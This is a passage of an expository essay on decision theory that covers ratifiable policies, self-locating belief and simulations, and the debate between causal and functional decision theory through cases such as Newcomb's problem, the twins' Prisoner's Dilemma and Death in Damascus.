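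Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and that any coordination between his choices at the two exits must happen before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is no less mysterious than their own. Why should the driver think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do a few minutes later, in circumstances that look identical to him?

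This is a fair question for someone who follows EDT. A causal decision theorist can answer that the present choice may well be evidence about the next one but does not cause it, because the driver will have forgotten the present choice by then. The reasoning that leads to 5/9 is also odd, because it accounts for the link between this choice and later ones but ignores the equally strong link with earlier ones.

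A more awkward problem for CDT is that it permits the best plan here but doesn't recommend it. Exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to abandon his plan, but he also has no reason to follow it instead of, say, exiting for certain this once. The same is true of any ratifiable policy that involves randomising.

### Why the best policy is ratifiable

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that what happened with the driver holds generally. In any finite problem of this kind, every advance-optimal policy is ratifiable for an agent who combines CDT with thirding. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later worked out exactly which policies are ratifiable. Write U(π) for the advance value of a policy π, and imagine changing π by moving a small share of its probability to some act a. In the form that Cooper and colleagues give, for an agent who has the same information at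 every choice, π is ratifiable if and only if

∂U(π)/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

The left-hand side is the rate at which the advance value changes as the policy starts to move towards a. So a policy is ratifiable when no such move would start to raise its advance value.

To see why, suppose that at each choice the agent has a tiny probability ε of dropping the old policy and doing a instead. On most runs this never happens. The chance that it happens exactly once is about ε times the expected number of choices, and the chance that it happens twice or more is proportional to ε², which is small enough to ignore. We can therefore find the change in advance value by multiplying the effect of a single departure in each situation by the expected number of times the agent will be in that situation, then adding up the results.

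CDT does nearly the same sum. It also considers a single departure while everything else stays fixed. And a thirder's probability of being in a situation is the expected number of visits to it, divided by the expected number of visits to all of them. The two sums therefore differ only by a constant factor:

rate of change in advance value = expected number of choices × CDT's expected gain from doing a once

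No change can raise the advance value of the best available policy, so CDT can't find a gain from departing from it either. With the 75 percent predictor, switching from two boxes to one raises the advance value by $250. The simulation exists only half the time, so the expected number of choices is 1.5, and $250 / 1.5 is about $167. This equals the difference between the $833 gain and the $667 loss in the thirder's row of the table. A halfer's probabilities don't produce this match, because a world's probability stays the same however many instances it contains.

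Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* also proves the theorem by considering small changes to a policy, and applies it to predictors that run simulations. A commenter noted that Piccione and Rubinstein had already published the result in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver problem.

### Ratifiable policies can be bad

The theorem does not work in reverse, as a small change to the driver's payoffs shows. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and the end of the highway 2. The driver should always continue. But if he expects to always exit, he must be at the first exit. If he continues just this once, he expects to leave at the second exit and get nothing, so he exits now and gets 1. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable, although it is worth only half as much as always continuing.

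The advance value of continuing with probability p is now 1 − p + 2p². It falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.875 at p = 1/4, then rises to 2 at p = 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 is the worst policy, but it too is ratifiable, because a small change in p from there, in either direction, barely changes the value.

Perhaps we can dismiss that last policy. If the driver became even slightly more likely to continue, CDT would favour continuing, so he would be unlikely to keep to the policy for long. Always exiting is more stable, because CDT still favours exiting for a driver who continues one time in ten. Taylor compares such cases, where the players are one person at different times, with games in which all the players want the same thing but can still get stuck because none of them can improve the outcome alone.

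One remedy is to choose the best policy while still at the bar and remember it. This could also work for a simulation, which would remember making the plan even though only the original made it. But then the agent selects the policy by planning ahead, and uses CDT only to confirm that departing from it gains nothing.

Finding the best policy can also be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 problems for agents that forget, including some in which an agent can't tell whether it is acting in the real world or in a simulated test. In general, finding the best policy for such problems is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished only on tiny problems. Ratifiable policies were much easier to find. Regret-matching methods, previously used mainly to solve two-player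 games such as poker, typically found them many times faster than standard gradient descent, and the policies were at least as good. For a large problem, an agent may have to settle for a ratifiable policy without knowing how much better the best one is.

### Predictors that respond to the odds

The results so far apply when every instance follows the agent's own policy. A predictor, or a person who thinks like the agent, may respond to that policy in a more complicated way. Cooper and colleagues describe this response with a dependence function. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the player's probability of taking one box and F(p) the predictor's probability of filling the opaque box. A predictor that copies the player perfectly has F(p) = p, and the 75 percent predictor has F(p) = 1/4 + p/2.

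If a set of simulations can reproduce the dependence function F(p), then the theorem applies, and CDT with thirding can endorse the best policy. To see which functions simulations can reproduce, suppose the predictor runs N simulations, each of which chooses independently with the player's probabilities, and then responds to their choices, perhaps partly at random. The probability of any particular sequence of choices is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. To find F(p), we multiply each product by the chance that the predictor fills the box after that sequence, and add up the results. None of those chances is negative, so F(p) must be a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. The same must be true of 1 − F(p), the probability of leaving the box empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can reproduce any F(p) that meets both conditions.

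The 75 percent predictor passes, since 1/4 + p/2 equals 3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p). A predictor with F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails. It always fills the box for people who decide by tossing a fair coin and never fills it for people who are certain what they will do. A simulation-based version would have to leave the box empty whenever all N simulations took both boxes, because simulations of a committed two-boxer always do that. But N simulations of a coin-tosser will occasionally all take both boxes too, so the predictor couldn't be certain to fill the box for coin-tossers.

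### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a sleeping drug and faces the decision twice, without remembering the first time on the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea cares only about her own outcome:

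| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins think alike, but Theodora is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Simulations can reproduce this, even though it looks arbitrary. Suppose that at each waking Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she does what most of them do, and otherwise she does the opposite. Over two wakings there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's position should give probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

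Suppose she is a simulation. Her choice affects Theodora's only if the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3 to her. Multiplying these together gives a gain of 4p(1 − p)F(p). If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating simply costs her 2. CDT's expected gain from cooperating is therefore

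6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

A policy that mixes cooperating and defecting is ratifiable only if this is zero, which happens when p is about 0.36 or about 0.88. Dorothea's advance value is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², so we can compare these policies with the two that don't involve randomising:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Advance value | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 (the worst) | Yes |
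| 0.88 | 2.19 (the best) | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires, but so is the worst. Always defecting and always cooperating have the same advance value, but of the two, only always defecting is ratifiable. If Dorothea is certain to do the same thing every time, the other two simulations always agree, so her vote never matters. She can affect only what the real Dorothea does, and defecting is better there.

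### When no set of simulations fits

In a second version of the story, Dorothea will take a drug that has a 20 percent chance of confusing her, and if it does, she will choose at random. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she will cooperate with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates at both wakings is also 0.8p + 0.1, so her probability of cooperating at each waking is the square root of that. Dorothea's advance value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best policy is always to intend to cooperate.

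A square root is not a polynomial, so no finite set of simulations can reproduce Theodora exactly, but they can come close. Suppose that at each waking she runs N simulations, sees what fraction of them cooperate, and acts as she would if that fraction were p. Cooper and colleagues show that this method approximates any continuous dependence function as closely as you like when N is large enough. In this example, when N is large enough, the only ratifiable policy is to always cooperate.

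The approximation works by making Dorothea nearly certain that she is a simulation. With 1,000 simulations at each waking, her probability of being the real Dorothea is 1/2,001. Each simulation also has much less influence, so the two effects balance and she makes the right choice. But nobody in the story runs thousands of simulations, and it is hard to see why a more accurate description of Theodora should make Dorothea less confident that she is the real Dorothea.

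Cooper and colleagues therefore also offer a method without imaginary simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. It uses the fact that whether a policy is ratifiable depends only on what small changes to it would do. For a choice between cooperating (C) and defecting (D), we can split the slope of the dependence function into two factors:

F′(p) = ρ × [τ(C) − τ(D)]

Here ρ is a nonnegative weight, and τ(C) and τ(D) are the probabilities that the other party would cooperate if Dorothea, finding herself in its place, chose C or D. An ordinary thirder counts the expected number of visits to each situation. Dorothea now multiplies each count by the weight of whoever acts there, then divides by the total to get her probabilities. If the dependence functions are differentiable (they have a slope at every point), a policy is ratifiable under this rule exactly when it meets the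 earlier derivative condition. All advance-optimal policies are therefore again ratifiable.

In the second version of the twins' story, one possible weighting gives the drugged Dorothea 0.8 and Theodora 2. Theodora acts twice, so the probability that Dorothea is herself is 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 2), or 1/6. If she is at one of Theodora's wakings, cooperating gains 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. If she is herself, cooperating loses 2. The expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2, or 1/6, so she should cooperate.

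### Are these probabilities beliefs?

Other weights work just as well. If Dorothea expects to cooperate every time, she can use a weight of 1 for both twins, as long as she adjusts the effects of her choice to match. Her probability of being herself is then 1/3 instead of 1/6, and cooperating is still the better choice. A larger weight is always possible, because a smaller effect can offset it.

So nothing in the story determines whether Dorothea should be 1/3 or 1/6 confident that she is Dorothea, which makes it hard to regard either number as a belief about who she is. If a predictor runs simulations, the number of simulations gives a thirder a definite answer, but without simulations, the probabilities are a way of keeping track of how other things respond to Dorothea's policy.

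Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that would justify good policies, not just the policies themselves. They require that an agent's self-locating beliefs not depend on what the agent wants, so nobody can get a good result by looking at the payoffs and then picking a convenient probability. But the weights still depend on how the predictor responds to the player, and a causal decision theorist may not consider every such response relevant. If a predictor reads the player's genes, Cooper and colleagues count one-boxing as the best policy, because they judge policies in advance as EDT would. At any time after the player's birth, CDT would instead favour a commitment to take both boxes. The method shows how CDT could reach the answer EDT favours in advance, but it gives a causal decision theorist little reason to want that answer.

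### Where every such theory fails

Suppose someone offers you a bottle of wine. Yesterday a predictor worked out whether there was any chance you would drink it, and poisoned the wine if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

But that policy isn't ratifiable. If you expect never to drink, the wine in front of you must be safe, so drinking it would gain you 1 if you are the real drinker. If you are somehow the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real drinker won't touch the wine either way. So CDT favours drinking as long as you give any probability to being the real drinker.

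Cooper and colleagues prove that drinking looks better under any theory of self-locating belief that meets three conditions they consider reasonable. First, you must give some probability to being an exact copy of yourself if one may exist. Second, you must think that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. Third, you must give no probability to situations that can't occur under your policy, such as facing poisoned wine when you never drink.

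The trouble arises because the predictor's response jumps suddenly from never poisoning the wine to always poisoning it once your probability of drinking rises above zero. If the predictor instead ran one simulation of you and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, which is ratifiable for a thirder. However many simulations a predictor runs, your probability of drinking could be above zero but too small to detect reliably. But if minds can be programs, a predictor might be able to read that probability from your source code, so the original case isn't merely a mathematical curiosity.

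Programs also raise a problem about randomising. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor simulates you and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take. If the simulation declines, the predictor puts the money in a box at random. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you should each pick a box at random, which earns you 50 cents on average. But if the simulation runs the same program as you with the same random numbers, it will always take the same box as you. Your box will then always be empty, so the best policy is to decline. You can't justify declining with CDT, because if you expect to decline, each box has an even chance of containing $3, and paying $1 for one of them looks like a good bet. Cooper and colleagues show that changing your probability of being the simulation doesn't help, as long as you think you might be the original.

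A much smaller difference between two agents can also cause trouble. Suppose twins who reason alike play a Prisoner's Dilemma, one wearing red shoes and the other blue. If the twin in red considers only the people she might be, given what she sees, she knows which twin she is, and CDT favours defecting. Cooper and colleagues allow her to assign some probability to being the other twin anyway, because otherwise CDT can't endorse the policy that is best in advance. But her sister's similar reasoning gives her no real reason to doubt which twin she is. She would have reason to doubt whether she was the twin or a simulation if her sister had predicted her choice by running a simulation that also saw red shoes.

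## Should one choose as if for every instance of one's decision procedure?

The twin in red shoes could have a reason to cooperate without doubting who she is. Her sister will reach the same conclusion she does, so she could ask which conclusion would be best for her if both acted on it. FDT turns this reasoning into a general rule. Its most persuasive example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one computer program.

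### Two copies of one program

Suppose you are a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, and you want money only for yourself. Someone makes an exact copy of you, runs it far away, and gives both of you identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 (cooperate) or take $1,000 for yourself (defect). Your winnings are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
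|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

David Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place. You can't influence the copy, and whatever it does, you get $1,000 more by defecting, so CDT favours defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so you both end up with $1,000.

Joe Carlsmith thinks this case refutes CDT. Unless something malfunctions, you and the copy have to do the same thing, so the only possible outcomes in the table are the ones where you get $1,000,000 or $1,000. Carlsmith imagines that you each have a whiteboard. If you want certain words to appear on the copy's board, you can just write them on your own, and you couldn't make the boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars. He concludes that you control what the copy does, although you don't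 cause it.

He also objects to the calculations that CDT requires. If you are 99 percent confident that the copy will defect, then under CDT, cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. But every program in your position that cooperates gets $1,000,000, not an average of $10,000.

Two-boxers often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. That objection is harder to make here, because there is no predictor and the money comes from the other player. But a causal decision theorist can reply that your program and its inputs allow only one output, so if you are in fact going to defect, the outcome in which you both cooperate is just as impossible as those in which only one of you does. Anyone who deliberates in a deterministic world has to consider acts that can't happen, so impossibility alone is no reason to ignore the mismatched outcomes. The dispute is about whether,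 when you consider an act you may not perform, you should hold fixed the copy's choice, because you can't affect it, or the match between your choices, because it is guaranteed.

So Carlsmith's argument is not a proof, but it is very hard to advise someone to defect when they know for certain that the copy will do whatever they do.

The argument gets weaker as the two programs become less alike. Carlsmith thinks it still holds with small copying errors, some randomness, or different coloured hats, as long as the choices stay strongly correlated. A light showing that the copy has already chosen is a bigger problem, because it may lead you to reason in a way that a copy without the light would not.

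### Doubting which copy you are

Against a predictor that runs simulations, CDT could favour one-boxing because the player might be the simulation. Under CDT, uncertainty about which one you are doesn't give selfish copies the same reason to cooperate. Cooperating costs you $1,000 whether you are the original or the copy, so defecting is better whatever probability you give to being each.

Doubt about whether you are the original or the copy would favour cooperating if you both wanted the original to have the money. Cooperating would then gain $1,000,000 if you were the copy and lose $1,000 if you were the original, an expected advantage of $499,500, just as in Newcomb's problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a different change of aims: if each twin cares about the other as much as about herself, CDT favours cooperating even when both know who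 they are. Schwarz would rather build agents like that than agents who follow FDT. But neither change settles what selfish agents should do.

Carlsmith also describes a version in which you know whether you are the original or the copy. The authorities alter the copy's values, so that you want to build utopias and it wants to make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks you should cooperate if your choices are still closely enough linked and you both gain enough from cooperating.

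### From superrationality to functional decision theory

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation of this kind in the 1980s under the name "superrationality". He argued that players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, so each should give the answer that is best if everyone gives it.

In 2006 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, suggested imagining practice rounds of Newcomb's problem with play money. The player finds the opaque box full whenever they take it alone and empty whenever they take both, no matter how cleverly they decide. When they then play for real money, they may feel that they can choose what the box contains. A two-boxer can reply that the player still gave up $1,000 in play money whenever they took only one box, so the practice rounds show how strong the correlation is but not which choice is rational.

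Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, aims to make superrationality precise. A timeless agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation. It works out which output would lead to the best result if every faithful instance returned it, and returns that output. In Newcomb's problem, one instance is in the player's head and another may be in the predictor's simulation. The predictor needn't run an exact copy, as long as its computation gives the same answer as the player's. A player who isn't sure the answers match can assign a probability to it.

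Yudkowsky argues that timeless agents have the advantage of being able to test their predictions. A timeless agent who expects only $1,000 from taking both boxes can try it once and will get $1,000. A causal agent who knows that he always takes both boxes expects to get nothing by taking one, but if he tries it and the predictor foresees the experiment, he gets a million dollars. Yudkowsky also gives the causal agent's reply that a fair test would need an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to push the player's hand towards one box. The player would then get nothing, as CDT implies. So each side can design an experiment that it would pass, and the results don't settle which experiment is relevant to a choice.

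Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea into FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in an academic philosophy journal. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes it as picking the output of your decision algorithm whose effects are best when you count every instance of the algorithm.

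### What depends on a decision procedure

FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. It holds between two systems when their outputs match because both compute the same function, whether or not one causes the other. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6,288 and 1,048, you can see 7,336 on one and know what the other shows, though neither affects the other. They don't need a shared history either, since one could have been built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

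Some matches don't involve subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink if the owner of the other had bought a green one. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

To define FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares start from a version of CDT based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The operation do(Act = a) sets the agent's act to a and recalculates everything downstream of it, while leaving everything else alone. The two rules are:

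CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), x)

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is the graph. In FDT the graph also has arrows from mathematical facts to the physical events that depend on them. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable for the output of the agent's own procedure, given P, G and x. The agent can use the variable without knowing its value, just as you can refer to the trillionth digit of pi without knowing it.

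For Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The player draws a graph in which one arrow runs from the procedure's output to their act and another runs from it to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and the act together determine the winnings.
2. The player sets the output to "one box". They then take one box, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so this output is worth $990,000.
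3. The player sets the output to "two boxes". They then take both, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so this output is worth $11,000.
4. The first figure is higher, so the procedure outputs "one box".

Under CDT the player would change only the act and leave the probability that the box is full as it was.

A player who follows FDT can be nearly certain that they will take one box and that the box is full. They still don't take both, because when they consider doing so, they suppose that their procedure has a different output and that the prediction changes with it. They don't think that their choice sends a signal into the past.

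The formulas also treat the observation x differently. Under CDT the agent uses x to rule out possibilities, while under FDT x only determines which output the agent is choosing. This is why FDT recommends taking a box with a visible bomb in it in MacAskill's Bomb case.

### Where FDT differs from its rivals

FDT gives the same figures as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but the two can disagree when a correlation involves no prediction. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 percent among people with the gene, and from 11 to 8 percent among people without it. But chewers die far more often than other people, because most of them have the gene, so EDT seems to favour giving up gum. FDT favours chewing it, since the gene doesn't compute anyone's decision procedure. Defenders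 of EDT reply that EDT favours chewing too, because anyone who notices a craving for gum already has evidence that they have the gene, and chewing adds no more.

"Cheating Death in Damascus", by Levinstein and Soares, describes a case in which FDT and CDT lead to different choices. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death promises to come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book perfectly predicts where each person will be. The man can stay, or he can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Under FDT he stays, because Death will be wherever his decision procedure sends him. Under CDT, Aleppo looks better the more confident he is that he will stay, and Damascus looks better the more confident he is that he will flee. On one version of CDT, he settles at a 50.05 percent probability of staying, where both options look equally good.

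Yudkowsky and Soares then offer him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Deciding by the coin would give him an even chance of living. But under CDT he should refuse to buy it, because he already evaluates his options as if he had an even chance, and that looks like a serious mistake. Schwarz answers that most causal decision theorists don't accept that CDT gets such cases wrong, and that he knows of no case that a properly stated CDT gets wrong.

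FDT agents don't win every game either. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a follower of another theory may win. Yudkowsky and Soares call such games unfair, but admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair as well, because the winnings depend on what is in a box, which the player can't affect.

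### One decision instead of two

When CDT favours one-boxing because the player may be a simulation, the player's choice affects either the prediction or which boxes the original takes, but never both. Under FDT, the player chooses the output of the decision procedure, which determines both. If the predictor is perfect, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000 more than two-boxing. This is twice the $499,500 advantage that CDT gives a player who is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, because CDT averages the effects of the two instances' choices and FDT adds them.

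The approaches can still disagree when the player is selfish. Suppose the player assigns probability 1/2 to being a simulation that will receive nothing. CDT then favours taking both boxes, as before. Under FDT, their choice determines what both instances do. One-boxing is worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 to them and two-boxing is worth 1/2 × $1,000, so FDT favours taking one box.

FDT also applies when the predictor's model has no point of view, since the model only has to match the procedure that produces your choice. Soares points out that this procedure may be a small part of a person, so someone might easily predict whether you will take one box even if they could never predict what you would draw on a whiteboard.

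### Are you the algorithm or one of its instances?

Carlsmith finds it deeply strange that a person could control a copy of themselves light years away. Soares thinks the strangeness comes from using "you" for one physical instance. If two identical instances have had the same experiences and are in identical rooms, he argues, no further fact makes only one of them you. In his view, you are both until they observe different things, so when you act, you act in two places. He admits this is a guess, but it is among his most confident guesses about such matters.

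If Soares is right, even CDT seems to favour cooperating with an exact copy, because your act includes pressing both buttons and its effects include both payments.

The opposing view is that an agent is one physical thing, so a copy of you is someone else, just as two cars of the same model are two cars. On this view, the copy's button press is its own act, and you can reasonably wonder which of the two you are even when you know every physical fact about both. Dr. Evil's predicament supports this view. Only Dup faces torture, so it is hard to dismiss "will it happen to me?" as an empty question when the man reading the message asks it. Soares can answer that the man is about to become two people with different futures, but the man still wouldn't know what to fear.

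When two people's minds match only in part, as when they work out the same simple game in the same way, Soares says that the shared algorithm controls them both, not that one person controls the other. Carlsmith, who identifies with his whole self, would still feel that he was controlling something far away. Carlsmith suspects that their remaining disagreement is about how best to talk about it.

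FDT doesn't require Soares's view of identity. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a computation is, and someone who thinks they are a single body can still consider what other bodies will do when choosing. Soares's view also gives FDT only limited support. It may explain why you should cooperate with an exact copy, but it doesn't extend to a predictor who has merely understood how you reason about boxes, because you and the predictor aren't identical.

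In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT implied that they should not have children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, because he must choose as if he were settling his father's choice as well as his own. Defenders can say that people who reason like this are more likely to exist. But he already exists, and it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable to settle a choice that his father made long ago.

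### Supposing that a function had a different output

FDT requires the player to consider what would happen if their procedure gave each of its possible outputs. But a deterministic procedure computes a mathematical function, and a function can't have any output except the one it has. If the player's function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

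Schwarz has three worries about supposing that FDT recommends something it doesn't. The first is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, we could prove that if it recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but also that the box would hold a million dollars, or a round square. The second is that the player's probabilities may stop making sense, because the player would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. The third is that it is unclear how much else should change when we suppose that FDT has a different output in one problem. If its outputs in other problems change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

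In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336 is false. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has any value. A player choosing between boxes clearly shouldn't be thinking about such a world. He says FDT is "a promissory note" until someone explains what the player should imagine instead.

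Bentham's Bulldog argues that this leaves FDT with no answer even in Newcomb's problem. A predictor will rarely run exactly the player's algorithm, so the player has to know what the predictor's algorithm would output in an impossible world where the player's own algorithm gave a different output. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle this.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. A player who is still deliberating is in a similar position, because they don't yet know which output is impossible.

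This helps with Schwarz's worry about probabilities, since people can be coherently unsure about mathematics they haven't worked out. But it doesn't tell the player what else to change. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the obvious method, asking what they would expect if they *learned* that their procedure outputs "two boxes", turns FDT into a form of EDT. A player would then one-box against a predictor that only reads genes, because learning that they one-box would be evidence that they have the right gene.

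Perhaps the rule should be restricted so that the player updates only their beliefs about other algorithms, which would exclude genes. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case where an algorithm checks people for a certain lesion, then harms the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. Not smoking would then be good news about the algorithm's output, so the restricted rule favours not smoking, even though smoking does no harm. FDT needs a way to distinguish an algorithm that tracks the player's reasoning from one that merely correlates with it, and nobody has found a general one.

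### A supposition that is merely false

Another response is to suppose something possible. Schwarz wonders why the player can't suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes", which may be false but isn't impossible. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops this idea, although Kocurek, who wrote it, is a causal decision theorist. We can suppose that the number of planets is nine without supposing that eight equals nine, because the Sun could have had another planet. Similarly, a player can suppose that "my decision algorithm" outputs "two boxes" by supposing that they had a different algorithm.

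Kocurek argues that this is enough to give FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. The agent needs the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it computes, and would stay certain whatever that function's output was. Few people are that certain, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for such agents. One approach is to treat the impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the agent's words mean, which keeps its probabilities coherent. He concedes that this isn't a complete theory, because the agent also needs to know which changes of meaning to consider.

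The merely false supposition, that you had been a different kind of agent, works well for a predictor that has studied you, because it would then have made a different prediction. It also works for a copy if the difference existed before the copying. But suppose that aliens who have never had contact with us built a program that happens to compute the same function as you do. Their program would have been the same even if you had been a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to cover this case too, and they seem to need the impossible supposition to do so. Without it, FDT comes close to the familiar advice to act as you would have wanted to commit to acting before anyone predicted or copied you.

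### Does causal decision theory have the same problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory also requires supposing impossible things. When its proponents ask what would happen if a two-boxer took one box and the prediction stayed the same, they imagine that the player's body does one thing while their decision function outputs another. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. Yudkowsky had earlier drawn a more careful comparison between the theories, writing that both causal and timeless agents imagine impossible worlds, but a causal agent could know that they are impossible, while a timeless agent doesn't yet know which of its imagined worlds are.

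Schwarz denies that CDT works like this. When we ask what would happen if you took one box, he says, we imagine that your decision function outputs "one box" as well. This isn't mathematically impossible, because something in your brain could have gone slightly differently just before you chose, so that you computed a different function while the box stayed as it was. The predictor would then have been wrong, which can happen if it is right 99 percent of the time. The charge is more convincing when the predictor can't make mistakes, because CDT then involves comparing outcomes that the problem's description rules out.

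A milder version of the reply is that nobody fully understands causal suppositions either. Philosophers still dispute what it means to change an act while holding the past fixed, and Pearl's definitions may be circular. But scientists have well-tested ways to discover what causes what from observation and experiment, so people can usually tell what CDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no comparable method exists for discovering what depends on an algorithm's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

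### Where does prediction begin?

MacAskill also argues that FDT makes too much depend on tiny differences. Suppose a physical process, such as a brain lesion, both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. Under FDT, the choice and the money are merely correlated, so the player should take both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent checks for the lesion and puts the money in the box for people who have it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to call this agent a predictor and recommend taking one box, though he can't see why adding the agent should matter.

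Defenders of FDT don't have to say that. The agent bases its prediction on the lesion, not on the player's reasoning, so they can recommend taking two boxes in both cases. But FDT then favours two-boxing against many reliable predictors, including any that use only genes or nationality. People who became one-boxers because one-boxers end up rich may feel that FDT no longer supports their view.

His second argument is harder to answer. He describes a long series of Newcomb problems in which the process gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a detailed model of the player's deliberation. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the start of the series and only one at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in between must reverse the recommendation.

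FDT's reversal is a problem if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, because the advantage of one-boxing then jumps from −$1,000 to nearly $1,000,000 in a single step. EDT also switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 percent, but the options are equally good at that point, so the switch makes little difference to the expected payoff.

Yudkowsky suggests giving the match a probability, which smooths out the jump for a player who is unsure what the predictor does. If r is the probability that the prediction depends on the player's procedure and always matches its output, the advantage of one-boxing is r × $1,000,000 − $1,000. It rises steadily with r and passes zero at r = 0.1 percent. But a player who knew every physical detail of the process could be unsure only about where dependence begins. FDT would then need either degrees of dependence, which nobody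 has defined, or a sharp boundary between processes that compute the player's procedure and processes that don't. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. If he is right, any such boundary would be arbitrary.

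## When do two physical systems run the same computation, and how many minds do they make?

To follow FDT, a player has to know which other systems compute their decision procedure. To judge how likely they are to be a simulation, they have to know how many other systems have a mind like theirs. If minds are computations, both answers depend on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The most obvious account of implementation implies that almost every physical system runs almost every program.

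### How a rock could run any program

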